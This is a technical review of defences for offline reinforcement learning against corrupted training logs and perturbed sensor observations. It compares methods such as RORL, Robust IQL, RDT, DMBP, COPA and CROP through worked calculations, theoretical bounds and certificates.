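Smoothing can reduce the damage from isolated errors if it spans several logged states. Suppose ten neighbouring states all have a true value of 100, but one has a false target of 1. A flexible network can fit all ten targets, leaving nine estimates correct and one wrong by 99. Very strong smoothing would pull all ten estimates to the mean of the targets, 90.1, leaving each wrong by 9.9. The errors still add up to 99, but the sum of their squares falls from 9,801 to about 980. An error of 9.9 is also less likely than one of 99 to make a bad action look better than a good one.

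When false targets lie both above and below the true value, averaging them partly cancels their errors. The average of 100 independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 17, has a standard deviation of about 1.7. Wide smoothing should therefore work best against random reward noise, but it would not cancel adversarial errors that all point the same way.

RORL's boxes are probably too small to do much averaging. As a rough estimate, suppose Walker2d's normalised states varied in only five independent directions, each normally distributed. With a radius of 0.03 and 302,000 logged states, the box around even the most typical state would overlap with fewer than 0.1 others on average. States from consecutive time steps are more alike than this estimate assumes, so some boxes will overlap, but a typical false target is unlikely to have many correct ones close enough to be averaged with it.

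### Adversarial training against poisoned data

A stronger argument for smoothing comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "cat" or "dog". Adversarial training looks for the small change to each example that most increases the model's error and trains the model to give the right label anyway. It was designed for perturbed inputs at test time, but Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) show in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that it can also defend against some poisoned training data.

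Tao and colleagues consider an attacker who slightly alters the training examples but leaves the labels correct. If no example has moved further than ε, each original lies within ε of its altered version. Adversarial training minimises the worst error within that distance, and the error on the original cannot exceed that worst error. Low adversarial error on the poisoned data therefore guarantees low ordinary error on the original data. In their experiments, adversarial training recovered much of the accuracy that such attacks destroy.

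The same reasoning applies to smoothing. If an estimate misses a correct target by 3 at the logged state and varies by at most 2 within the box, it misses the target by at most 5 at any true state inside the box.

This could matter for stealthy poisoning of a robot's log. An attacker might shift the ankle reading by 0.02 standard deviations whenever the robot pushes off with its left leg. An ordinary policy might learn to use this shift as the signal to push off, and would then fail on a robot whose readings lack it. A policy trained to act similarly on all observations within a radius of 0.07 cannot rely on a signal that small. Tao and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the defence prevents the model from depending too much on features that a slight change can reverse.

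*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to data poisoning, while *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) concerns poisons built to defeat it. So adversarial training is not a general defence, even for labelled examples.

Tao and colleagues' guarantee depends on small changes and correct labels, and the standard corruption tests break both conditions. On Walker2d, the tests move state coordinates by up to 14 times RORL's policy-smoothing radius. False rewards and next states give the Q-function wrong labels. If a label is 1 when it should be 100, successful adversarial training keeps the estimate close to 1 throughout the perturbation box.

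Even small changes to the data can also cause large errors in value learning. Unlike an image label, which stays fixed throughout training, a value target includes the Q-function's own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose every logged next state is slightly wrong, and smoothing limits the resulting error in V(s′) to 2 points. If the errors all have the same sign, they carry over from one target to the next, and with γ = 0.99 they can add up to 2 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 198 points.

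## Why do methods for corrupted data protect only partly against perturbed observations?

Most defences against data corruption help an agent learn the right values and actions from a bad log, but do not limit how far its action moves when a reading is slightly wrong. For a small error δ in the observation, the action changes by about

Δa ≈ J · δ,

where J is a matrix containing the slope of each action coordinate with respect to each state coordinate. If a torque has a slope of 2 with respect to the knee angle, an error of 0.1 in the angle changes the torque by 0.2. RORL's policy smoothing keeps such changes small. Robust IQL has no comparable term in any of its losses, and only some parts of the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) could have this effect.

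### Defences that change targets, weights or data

The Huber loss in Robust IQL limits how strongly a bad value target can influence the Q-function, but not how steeply the Q-function changes between nearby states. Suppose two logged states 0.2 standard deviations apart both have a value target of 100. One Q-function stays at 100 between them, while another equals 100 at both states but rises to 150 halfway. Both have a Huber loss of zero, because the loss compares estimates with targets only at the logged states.

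The Huber loss also does not apply to the policy, which still learns by weighted imitation. Taking a quantile of the Q-ensemble changes the weight on each logged action, but the policy's loss does not penalize it for outputting very different torques at a state 0.05 standard deviations away from a logged one.

RDT's Gaussian weights and data correction have the same limitation, because they depend only on prediction errors at the logged time steps. A model that predicted the next state could help detect a false reading at deployment, but RDT does not include one. When Xu and colleagues added state prediction to the Decision Transformer, scores fell on the kitchen and hand tasks. Using the predictions to correct logged states also lowered scores.

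Both methods also rescale each state coordinate to a standard deviation of one, which can make a policy more sensitive to errors in a coordinate that normally varies little. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, a policy whose action changes by 2 per normalised unit of that angle changes its action by 20 per radian.

### Dropout and memory

RDT's embedding dropout does affect sensitivity, because it discourages the network from relying on any one feature. The effect is easiest to calculate for a single output that adds up features hᵢ with weights wᵢ. If training drops each feature with probability p and scales up the others to compensate, the expected squared error is the ordinary squared error plus

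p / (1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²hᵢ².

The multiplier in front of the sum is 0.11 at p = 0.1 and 0.43 at p = 0.3. The penalty is smallest when the network spreads its weight evenly over features that carry the same information. If every hᵢ equals 1, one feature with a weight of 2 gives a sum of 4, while ten features with weights of 0.2 each give a sum of 0.4.

Spreading the weight protects against noise and isolated faults, but not against the worst case. If each of the ten features comes from a different sensor, one faulty sensor has a tenth of its former effect on the action. Independent random errors of up to ε partly cancel, so their typical effect falls from 1.15ε to 0.37ε. But an attacker who shifts all ten readings in the same direction still changes the action by 2ε.

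RDT drops features after a linear layer that mixes all the state coordinates, so the features may not come from different sensors. An error in one knee sensor could corrupt ten of them at once.

RDT's memory of the last 20 steps could also help. If the errors at each step are independent, the network can use earlier readings to correct the current one. It also receives its own past actions, which observation perturbation does not alter. The memory helps less against a lasting offset, such as a sensor that always reads ten degrees too high, because all 20 readings contain the same error.

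However, memory alone is not enough, since the plain Decision Transformer in the joint experiment had the same 20-step memory as RDT and still got markedly worse as the perturbations grew. Something RDT adds must account for the difference, and embedding dropout is the most likely candidate because it acts on the inputs.

No published ablation tests this explanation. Xu and colleagues added RDT's components to a Decision Transformer one at a time, removed them from RDT one at a time, and varied the history length, but they reported results only under data corruption. Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested their reduced versions of Robust IQL only with true observations. Running the existing variants of RDT with noisy observations would need no new training and would show which component matters.

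Longer histories improved the Decision Transformer's scores on the kitchen tasks, where rewards are rare, but on the walking and hopping robots the return-to-go mattered more. If the same pattern holds under perturbed observations, memory would protect RDT less on Walker2d than in the kitchen. There is also little room to strengthen the dropout, because with corrupted actions a probability of 0.1 helped but 0.5 or more could lower performance.

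### Can corrupted states act as useful noise?

Training on a corrupted log could accidentally make a policy less sensitive to perturbed observations. In 1995, Christopher Bishop showed that adding a little random noise to a network's training inputs has approximately the same effect as penalising outputs that change sharply with the input. Random corruption of the logged states also adds noise to the training inputs.

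Statisticians study this effect as errors-in-variables regression. Suppose the correct action is a = 2s, where s has a variance of 1, and corruption adds a random number between −1 and 1 to 30% of the logged states. That random number has a variance of 1/3, so the noise variance over the whole log is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. The best straight-line fit to the corrupted log has a slope of

2 × 1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 1.82.

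The policy's sensitivity falls by only 9%, and the policy is now slightly wrong when the observation is correct. At s = 2, it outputs 3.64 instead of 4.

For small perturbations, the fitted rule's lower sensitivity usually doesn't make up for its error. With a radius of 0.1, the worst false reading changes the action by 0.2 under the correct rule and by 0.18 under the fitted one. But the fitted rule has an error of 0.18 × |s| even without a perturbation, so its worst total error is smaller only when s is between −0.1 and 0.1. If s is normally distributed, that is about 8% of the time. Under random noise, the fitted rule has a lower mean squared error only if the radius exceeds about 0.38 standard deviations, which is larger than any radius that Yang, Bai and colleagues used to attack RORL.

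Noise in the log may be more useful when two sensors measure the same thing. On a clean log, a policy could put a slope of 2 on one sensor and ignore the other. If both sensors have independent noise with a variance of 0.1, the best linear fit puts a slope of 0.95 on each. An error in one sensor then has less than half the effect it had before, though errors in both still add up to nearly as much.

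These calculations assume that the network averages over the noise. Training with deliberate noise usually draws a new error each time it uses an example, so the network cannot memorise the errors. In a corrupted log, however, each altered state keeps the same error throughout training. On a hand log of 10,000 transitions, RDT's training uses each transition roughly 13,000 times, which gives a large network many chances to fit individual errors.

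Ayabe and colleagues tested whether perturbed training data improves robustness at deployment, but they perturbed actions instead of observations. They changed every torque in an expert's log by up to 30% and left the rewards and next states unchanged. They then tested the trained agents with correct torques, randomly perturbed torques and torques perturbed by an adversary. The table gives the average returns of three offline methods under these conditions, in that order.

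| Robot | Original log | Random changes to the log | Adversarial changes to the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 / 1,624 / 376 | 2,525 / 1,619 / 444 | 454 / 523 / 333 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,814 / 7,756 / 595 | 8,687 / 6,260 / 437 | 857 / 1,805 / 21 |
| Ant | 4,467 / 4,008 / 1,689 | 4,438 / 3,982 / 2,036 | 1,069 / 1,459 / 233 |

Random changes to the log raised returns slightly against the adversary on Hopper and Ant, but Ayabe and colleagues consider the gains too small to count as an improvement. On HalfCheetah, returns fell under all three conditions. Adversarial changes to the log made the agents perform very poorly even when the torques at deployment were correct.

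Ayabe and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to missing outcomes: the log records what happened after the original torque, not after the changed one, so the agent cannot learn how to compensate for the change. The random changes should also have little effect because they average zero, so a policy that averages over them learns the original actions. The adversarial changes probably push in a consistent direction, so the policy learns the shifted actions.

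This experiment shows that training an agent on data containing a disturbance does not necessarily prepare it for the same disturbance at deployment. It does not settle whether training on noisy states helps against noisy observations, because noise in the states changes the policy's inputs, whereas noise in the actions changes its labels.

### Memorised errors can make a policy easier to attack

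A network that fits individual errors in its training data can become much more sensitive to small changes in its input than one trained on clean data. Suppose the correct torque is 0.5 in two logged states 0.1 standard deviations apart, and corruption changes one of the logged torques to 1.5. A policy that fits both has an average slope of 10 between them. An attacker who can perturb the robot's observation by up to 0.1 standard deviations can then move it from the correctly labelled state to the other one and change the torque by 1.

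Research on image classifiers supports this mechanism. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) made a dataset by repeatedly adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They flipped some labels and trained a network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. In some tests, the network still classified nearly all new images correctly but became much easier to fool with small perturbations. Most of the perturbed images that fooled it lay close to mislabelled training images.

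The network learned the correct labels first, and it was harder to attack early in training, before it had fitted the wrong ones. When the added image noise was so small that the network could not distinguish the mislabelled images from the others, it never fitted the wrong labels and remained robust.

Adversarial training reduced this memorisation but didn't prevent it. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network fitted all of the random labels. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training labels, 994 of them random. But 9,000 of the 60,000 training images had random labels, so it must still have fitted most of them. It also tended to ignore rare but correct examples, much as uncertainty weighting discounts them in offline reinforcement learning.

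Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that this fragility is unavoidable with enough data. Let c be the share of wrong labels, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. If the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ (8N / c) · log(2N / q),

then with probability at least 1 − q, any classifier that fits every label is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. With this much data, wrong labels occur in so many of the balls that a large share of inputs have one within the attacker's reach.

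The theorem needs far more data than a robot's log contains. Even if Walker2d's states varied in only five independent directions, each over a range of four standard deviations, the theorem would need about 190 million transitions for a radius of 0.3, a wrong-label rate of 30% and q = 0.05. The medium-replay log has 302,000. Paleka and Sanyal acknowledge that image networks also become fragile with far less data than the theorem requires, and argue that the way networks generalise makes the problem worse.

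Paleka and Sanyal also found that random label errors are nearly as harmful in this respect as the worst errors an attacker could choose, given slightly more data and a slightly larger radius. Mistakes by human labellers did less damage than random errors at the same rate. If this carries over to robots, the random corruption in standard tests may make policies more fragile than natural recording errors would.

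Corruption defences could reduce sensitivity indirectly by this route. With β = 10, RDT gives a logged action that differs from its prediction by 1 a weight of about 0.00005, so the action has little influence on the network. This protection ends once the network has fitted a wrong action, because the prediction error is then zero and the weight returns to 1. Data correction can remove the wrong action before that happens. Xu and colleagues start it halfway through training, when between 80% and 90% of the actions it flags are corrupted. Robust IQL has less of this protection because its policy loss does not reduce an action's weight for being far from the policy's prediction.

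Apparently no one has published a test of whether wrong actions in a log make a policy easier to attack. Both papers on label noise study classifiers, whose output can flip from one class to another, whereas a policy's output usually changes gradually and a robot may recover from one bad torque. The joint experiment cannot show whether wrong actions have this effect, because it included no agents trained on clean logs. A researcher could start without a simulator, by training the same method on a clean and a corrupted log and measuring how far each policy's action can move when the observation varies within a fixed radius of the true state.

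### Cleaning the observation instead

Another way to deal with a sensitive policy is to correct the reading before the policy receives it. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) does this with a diffusion model trained on the log. At each time step, the model takes the noisy reading, the robot's last action and its own estimates of the previous states. It removes noise from the reading gradually, in 50 parallel runs, and passes the average result to an ordinary offline agent.

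Each estimate depends on earlier ones, so errors can build up over an episode. To limit this buildup, Yang and Xu train the model on short sequences in which its own estimates replace some of the true earlier states. Without this step, robustness on Hopper got worse as training went on.

The table shows normalised scores for agents trained on medium-replay logs. The three numbers are for true observations, noisy observations, and noisy observations cleaned by DMBP, in that order. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.15 in the sensors' raw units, so this value is not directly comparable with the radii in RORL's own tests. Diffusion Q-learning is an offline method that uses a diffusion model to keep its policy close to the logged actions.

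| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 47.0 / 28.8 / 44.6 | 96.9 / 33.7 / 80.7 | 79.9 / 48.6 / 73.6 |
| Diffusion Q-learning | 47.7 / 24.2 / 44.6 | 95.7 / 17.9 / 72.2 | 93.1 / 19.2 / 91.3 |
| RORL | 66.7 / 30.3 / 58.4 | 103.1 / 51.1 / 104.2 | 88.7 / 89.4 / 89.0 |

DMBP recovers most of the lost performance for the two agents without smoothing. It also helps RORL considerably on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so smoothing and cleaning can work together. On Walker2d, this noise doesn't lower RORL's performance, so DMBP has no loss to recover.

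The results are weaker on expert logs. On HalfCheetah, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered conservative Q-learning's score from 93.0 to 7.4, and DMBP raised it only to 40.5. An expert's log contains few states where the robot is off course, so the model may have too few examples to recognise such states.

Yang and Xu also tested an attacker who draws 20 random false readings, cleans each with DMBP and picks the cleaned state that most changes the agent's action. With only 20 candidates, this is a weak search. For medium-replay agents on Hopper at a radius of 0.1, DMBP raised the score under this attack from 32.1 to 88.9 for conservative Q-learning, but only from 9.9 to 38.3 for Diffusion Q-learning. In a few cases, DMBP lowered the score. Under a lowest-value attack on Hopper with expert data, RORL scored 79.8 without DMBP and 59.4 with it.

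DMBP can also fill in readings from sensors that have stopped working. On the medium-replay logs, agents lost little performance when up to five coordinates were missing, of 11 on Hopper and 17 on each of the other two robots. Smoothing is poorly suited to this fault because a missing reading can differ from the true value by far more than the smoothing radius.

Cleaning has practical drawbacks. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses diffusion in a similar way for agents that play video games. Diffusion brought perturbed images closer to the true ones at all three attack strengths tested, but more denoising steps made the agent slower. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), DMBP needs the true state at the start of an episode, and the user has to set the number of denoising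 steps by hand for each scale and type of noise. That paper studies observations that contain an offset, and its method removes the estimated offset before applying DMBP.

All of DMBP's results come from models trained on unperturbed logs. A model trained on a corrupted log would probably learn to reproduce the errors, which is the problem that led Liu and colleagues to develop ADG. The model could also treat a false reading at deployment as real.

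Training on corrupted states can make a model worse at correcting a false reading. Suppose the previous steps predict one coordinate of the current state with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reading is wrong by 0.5, and the model assumes sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. An ideal model trained on clean states would reduce the error from 0.5 to 0.05. If 30% of the logged states contained random errors of up to 1, an ideal model of that log would reduce it to about 0.20. It would treat the false reading as partly real because many logged states were displaced by similar amounts. The calculation assumes that the earlier states are correct, so a model that also learned from corrupted histories would probably do worse.

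ADG cannot simply replace DMBP at deployment, because ADG cleans each time step using the steps before and after it, and a robot choosing its next action does not yet have the later readings.

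## What can be guaranteed against each threat?

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. For each threat, researchers have proved bounds on how much return a policy or method can lose. They have also developed certificates, which are guarantees that a user can calculate for one trained policy, such as how wrong an observation can be before the policy's action changes.

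### The two bounds side by side

For perturbed observations, Huan Zhang and colleagues, who defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process, proved that every policy π satisfies

max [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R.

V(s) is the policy's value with true observations, and Ṽ(s) is its value under the strongest adversary. The first maximum is over all states s, and the second also covers every false reading ŝ in the box around s. R is the largest possible absolute value of the reward. D is the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

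Policy smoothing reduces D, so the bound explains why smoothing should help, but it rarely gives a useful number. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 3, α is about 59,400, but no state is worth more than 300, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005. If the policy draws a torque from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, D exceeds that limit once a false reading shifts the mean by more than about 0.0013. For a deterministic policy, such as Robust IQL's in its main tests, D is 1 whenever a false reading changes the torque at all.

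For corrupted data, Yang, Zhong and colleagues proved a bound for plain IQL:

V₁ − V₂ ≤ √(2M) · R/(1 − γ)² · (√e₁ + √e₂) + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N).

V₁ is the value of the policy that IQL learns from clean data, and V₂ is the value of the one it learns from the corrupted log. e₁ and e₂ measure IQL's error in imitating the better logged actions in the clean and corrupted cases, and they usually shrink as the number of transitions N grows. M describes coverage. If M is 5, the behaviour that IQL imitates visits no state-action pair more than five times as often as it appears in the data.

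The total corruption ζ is the sum of 2ζᵢ + log ζᵢ′ over all transitions. For transition i, ζᵢ is the most that a false reward or next state can change the value target, and ζᵢ′ is the largest factor by which corruption changes the probability of any action in that transition's state. Because of the logarithm, false actions add much less to ζ than false rewards do. A tenfold change in an action's probability adds 2.3, while a reward wrong by 27 adds 54.

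The last term of the bound vanishes with more data only if ζ grows more slowly than N. At a fixed corruption rate, ζ/N stays constant. The standard test's random rewards make up 30% of the log. If the true reward is always 3, they are wrong by about 15 on average, so ζ/N is about 9. Even with M at its minimum of 1, the last term is about 180,000, for a policy worth 300.

The proof also assumes that IQL has found the correct value function, which false next states prevent in practice. Yang, Zhong and colleagues support this assumption with a separate result for the Huber loss, which allows heavy-tailed errors in the value targets but requires them to average zero. An adversary can violate this condition by pushing every target in the same direction. The standard random rewards also violate it, because they average 0 instead of 3.

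Neither bound limits the quantity in the other. A robot that never moves has D = 0, however bad its policy is. If ζ is zero and the imitation is perfect, IQL learns the policy it would have learned from clean data, but that policy may still change sharply between neighbouring states, which would make D large.

The two bounds can be added, however. The bound for perturbed observations holds for every policy, including one trained on a corrupted log, so

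total loss ≤ corruption bound + α · max D(π₂(·|s), π₂(·|ŝ)),

where π₂ is the policy learned from the corrupted log. This covers both threats on paper, but someone still has to make π₂ smooth, because nothing in the corruption bound does so. At γ = 0.99, both terms are also usually far too large to be useful.

### How much corruption can any method withstand?

Xuezhou Zhang, Yiding Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked what the best possible method could achieve. They studied linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d features. An attacker may replace a share c of the transitions with anything. They proved that, for every method, there is an environment in which the learned policy will probably fall short of the best one by an amount of order

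d · H · c,

where H is the number of steps in an episode. Collecting more data does not reduce this loss.

To see why d matters, suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with its own feature, and 10,000 logged transitions. At least one combination appears in no more than 100 of them. An attacker who can change 0.5% of the log can make all 50 changes to that combination. If rewards are 0 or 1, changing 50 of them from 0 to 1 raises the combination's average reward by at least 0.5. The learner cannot determine from the log whether the action is really that good, and a wrong guess can reduce its reward by the same amount at every step.

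Ignoring constants, a 30% corruption rate makes learning hopeless in the worst case once there are four features. Robust IQL still achieves an average score of 60 at that rate, probably in part because the benchmark spreads the corruption evenly. Even in the benchmark's adversarial version, the experimenter randomly selects which transitions to alter. Good scores therefore do not show how a method would cope with an attacker who targets rare but important situations.

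Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues also designed a method that comes close to this limit. It works backwards from the last step of the episode and fits the values with regression that tolerates outliers. If the data cover every direction of the feature space well, its loss from corruption is of order H³dc, which matches the lower bound except in H. With poorer coverage, the method needs a pessimism penalty and its loss grows with √c instead of c. It also has to know c in advance.

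It has been proved that no method can avoid needing to know how much of the log is corrupted. Suppose a log contains 1,000 choices between two actions. The first action appears 100 times and always earned a reward of 1, while the second appears 900 times and earned 0.5 on average. The log may be clean, in which case the first action is better, or the first action may really earn 0 and an attacker changed all 100 of its rewards. A method that learns correctly from clean data must choose the first action, so it loses 0.5 per choice if there was an attack. Users may therefore have to estimate how much of a log is wrong.

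These bounds are of little use when there are more features than transitions, as is common with neural networks. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by assuming that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions. With limited coverage, its bound grows with √s instead of √d. If 20 of 10,000 features matter, the bound is about 22 times smaller. The method avoids a separate pessimism penalty for each state and action because such penalties become too large in this setting.

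### What RORL's theorem covers

In their linear analysis of RORL, Yang, Bai and colleagues also bounded the gap between the best policy and RORL's by the expected sum, over the best policy's steps, of

Γ = b · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

Here φ is again the feature vector, b is a constant, and the matrix Λ measures how much data lies in each direction of the feature space. The penalty Γ is large where data are scarce. Smoothing adds to Λ, which makes Γ smaller than in PBRL. For a single normalised coordinate and a radius of 0.03, the reduction is only about 0.015%. It matters more in directions that the log does not cover.

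The theorem concerns performance with true observations and assumes an uncorrupted dataset. Rewards and next states do not appear in Γ, so falsifying 30% of them could make the learned policy worse without changing Γ.

### Certificates for perturbed observations

A certificate can be much tighter than a general bound because it uses the trained network's own outputs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. CROP adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times, averages the resulting Q-values and takes the action with the highest average. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action cannot change as long as the error in the reading is shorter than

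r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Suppose values range from 0 to 300, and the average is 200 for pushing off with the left leg and 150 for the right. Then q₁ is 0.667, q₂ is 0.5 and r is 0.215σ. With σ = 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.022. This radius limits the length of the whole error vector, so if all 17 readings may be wrong at once, each can be wrong by about 0.005. If the second action averages 198 instead, the limit per reading falls to about 0.0002. Attacks on RORL changed each reading by up to 0.3. A larger σ makes the averaged Q-values smoother but also brings the values of different actions closer together, so more noise does not always give a larger radius.

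CROP takes the trained network as given, so if training on a corrupted log makes the network assign a value of 200 to the wrong leg, CROP will certify the choice of that leg.

Later work certifies the return of a whole episode. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, do this for users who care about bad outcomes as well as the average. They measure performance by

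(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)], with β < 0,

which penalises variation. With β = −0.02, a policy that earns 50 or 150 with equal probability is worth about 78, although its average is 100. Li and colleagues found that training with some risk aversion usually raised the certified minimum, especially against larger perturbations. Too much made the policies overly cautious and lowered it again.

Their attacker has one budget for the whole episode. Under the usual Euclidean measure, a budget of 1 spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows an error of length 0.03 at each step. Shifting all 17 Walker2d readings by 0.1 at every step would require a budget of about 13.

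### Certificates for corrupted data

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) limits the influence of each logged trajectory by splitting the log into, say, 50 parts and training a separate policy on each. The 50 policies then vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part based only on the trajectory itself, so adding or removing one affects only one policy. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the new one may land in a different part.

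Suppose 31 policies vote for left, 15 for right and 4 for standing still, and right wins ties. The number of changes that cannot alter the result is

(31 − 15 − 1) / 2 = 7.5, rounded down to 7.

If seven voters switch from left to right, left still wins by 24 to 22. An eighth switch would produce a tie, which right wins. The vote therefore withstands seven added or removed trajectories, or three replacements, however extreme they are. The calculation also works when the user has only the poisoned log. If that log differs from the clean one by at most seven additions or removals, the clean log would have produced the same action.

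The guarantee is weakest when the vote is close. In an example from Wu and colleagues, six policies split evenly, so a single change could decide the action. Counting the policies' votes from the last seven time steps makes the result 36 to 6, which withstands two changes. This method helped in the video game Freeway, where the same action is often right for several steps, but generally did not help in the game Breakout or a highway driving task.

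To certify total reward, COPA has to follow every sequence of actions that poisoning could cause. This requires a list of separate actions and an environment without randomness, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. Liu, Cullen and colleagues avoid the search by using differential privacy, a technique for protecting individual records. They add noise during training so that no transition or trajectory has much influence on the resulting policy. If total reward lies between 0 and B, one version of their guarantee is

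reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−ρ) · (reward without poisoning − Bδ),

where δ is a small constant and ρ grows with the number of changes to the log. When ρ reaches about 0.7, the guarantee is half the original reward. It applies to the average over the noise in training, not to each trained policy.

This approach also works with continuous actions and random environments. On HalfCheetah, IQL scored 96.5 without added noise and 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at three increasing noise levels. The next table gives results for the learning algorithm DQN on two video games. "Tolerated" is the average number of trajectories that could be poisoned without changing the chosen action.

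| Method | Freeway score | Freeway tolerated | Breakout score | Breakout tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 20.1 | none certified | 385.4 | none certified |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At similar scores, medium noise tolerates almost six times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA on Freeway but only slightly more on Breakout. Liu, Cullen and colleagues report a much larger advantage for total reward on Freeway. Their method guarantees at least half the reward with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, while COPA guarantees this with only 0.008% poisoned. But 0.008% of their 976 Freeway trajectories is less than one, so COPA's figure presumably comes from a larger dataset. COPA's search also covered only 400 of the game's 2,000 steps.

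These certificates suit an attacker who makes a few extreme changes, but the standard corruption test makes far too many for them to cover. If 30% of transitions are wrong independently, a 20-step trajectory has less than a 0.1% chance of being entirely correct, so practically every COPA voter is trained on false data. Counting altered transitions instead of whole trajectories does not help much either. On Freeway, high noise protected the average action against 160 altered transitions out of two million, while a 30% rate would alter 600,000.

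### Could one certificate cover both threats?

Combining COPA's vote with CROP's averaging should protect agents that choose from a list of actions against both corrupted training data and perturbed observations. Each of the 50 policies would average its Q-values over noisy copies of the observation before voting, and CROP's formula would give the radius of perturbation within which that policy's vote cannot change.

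Suppose 38 policies vote for left and 12 for right, and right wins ties. COPA alone would tolerate (38 − 12 − 1) / 2 = 12.5, so 12 changes to the log. Now suppose the reading may also be wrong by up to ε, and only 33 of the left votes have a certified radius of at least ε. In the worst case, the other five switch and the vote is 33 to 17. The number of tolerable changes falls to

(33 − 17 − 1) / 2 = 7.5, rounded down to 7.

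The left action is then safe against any seven added or removed trajectories combined with any false reading within ε. Each policy whose vote the perturbation could change reduces the margin that protects against poisoning. If every step of an episode has such a certificate, neither threat can change the agent's choices in that episode, but a single uncertified step removes this guarantee.

The biggest problem would probably be a shortage of data. Splitting Walker2d's medium-replay log into 50 parts leaves about 6,000 transitions for each policy, and some offline methods already fail when trained on a tenth of a log. Running the agent would also take much more computation, since 1,000 noisy copies per policy would mean 50,000 network evaluations for every decision. The radii are estimated from random samples, so each has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1%, all 50 radii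 at a given step have at least a 95% chance of being correct.

Voting is also a problem for walking robots because their torques are continuous, so two policies will almost never propose exactly the same values. The agent could instead use the median of the 50 proposed values for each torque. Seven poisoned policies can move a median by at most seven places in the sorted list, which limits the change in torque if the other policies roughly agree. To cover false readings as well, the designer would need a limit on how much each policy's torque can change when the readings change by up to ε, and CROP does not provide one.

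None of these certificates covers both threats. COPA and the method of Liu, Cullen and colleagues guarantee performance only if the observations are true, while CROP and the method of Li and colleagues take the trained policy as given. It is unclear whether anyone has built a combined certificate, but many of the parts exist. For example, COPA adapts its search for the lowest possible reward from CROP's.

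## Which mechanisms do the two defences share, and where do they conflict?

RORL and Robust IQL address different threats, but both train an ensemble of Q-functions, treat disagreement among them as a warning, and rescale every state coordinate to a standard deviation of one. A combined method could keep the rescaling as it is, because random corruption of 30% of the states raises a coordinate's measured standard deviation by only about 5%. A smoothing radius of 0.07 would then cover about 0.073 on the scale of the clean data. The ensembles are harder to combine because the two methods use disagreement for different purposes.

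### One measure with two uses

RORL penalises disagreement among Q-functions outside the dataset, in perturbed states and for the actions the policy would take there, while Robust IQL penalises it on the dataset's own transitions, where it may be a sign of corruption. Yang, Zhong and colleagues call this the essential difference between Robust IQL's penalty and earlier ones.

The size of Robust IQL's penalty depends on the number of Q-functions K and the quantile α. If the estimates follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the quantile is on average about

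m − Φ⁻¹(p) · σ, where p = [(1 − α)(K − 1) + 0.625] / (K + 0.25).

With five Q-functions and α = 0.25, the penalty is 0.50σ, about a third of what taking the lowest of ten costs.

The two penalties can conflict over a sample that is rare but correct. Suppose a log contains one transition in which a stumbling robot catches itself with an unusually long step. The table compares this step with two others, on a scale where the state's value is 0. It applies RORL's penalty once, with λ = 1, and Robust IQL's penalty at 0.50σ.

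| Step | Mean estimate | Disagreement σ | After RORL's penalty | After Robust IQL's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long step, logged once | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary step, logged often | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Step absent from the log | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 | not considered |

RORL's penalty rules out the untried step and leaves the long step ranked first. Robust IQL's penalty ranks the ordinary step above the long one, and with β = 3 the long step's weight in the policy loss falls from about 4.5 to 1. That would be the right outcome if the transition were false, but it is correct, so the agent learns little from the only recovery in the log, and a robot with faulty sensors is especially likely to need to recover. The ensemble cannot distinguish the two cases, because σ measures how uncertain a value is but not the cause of the uncertainty.

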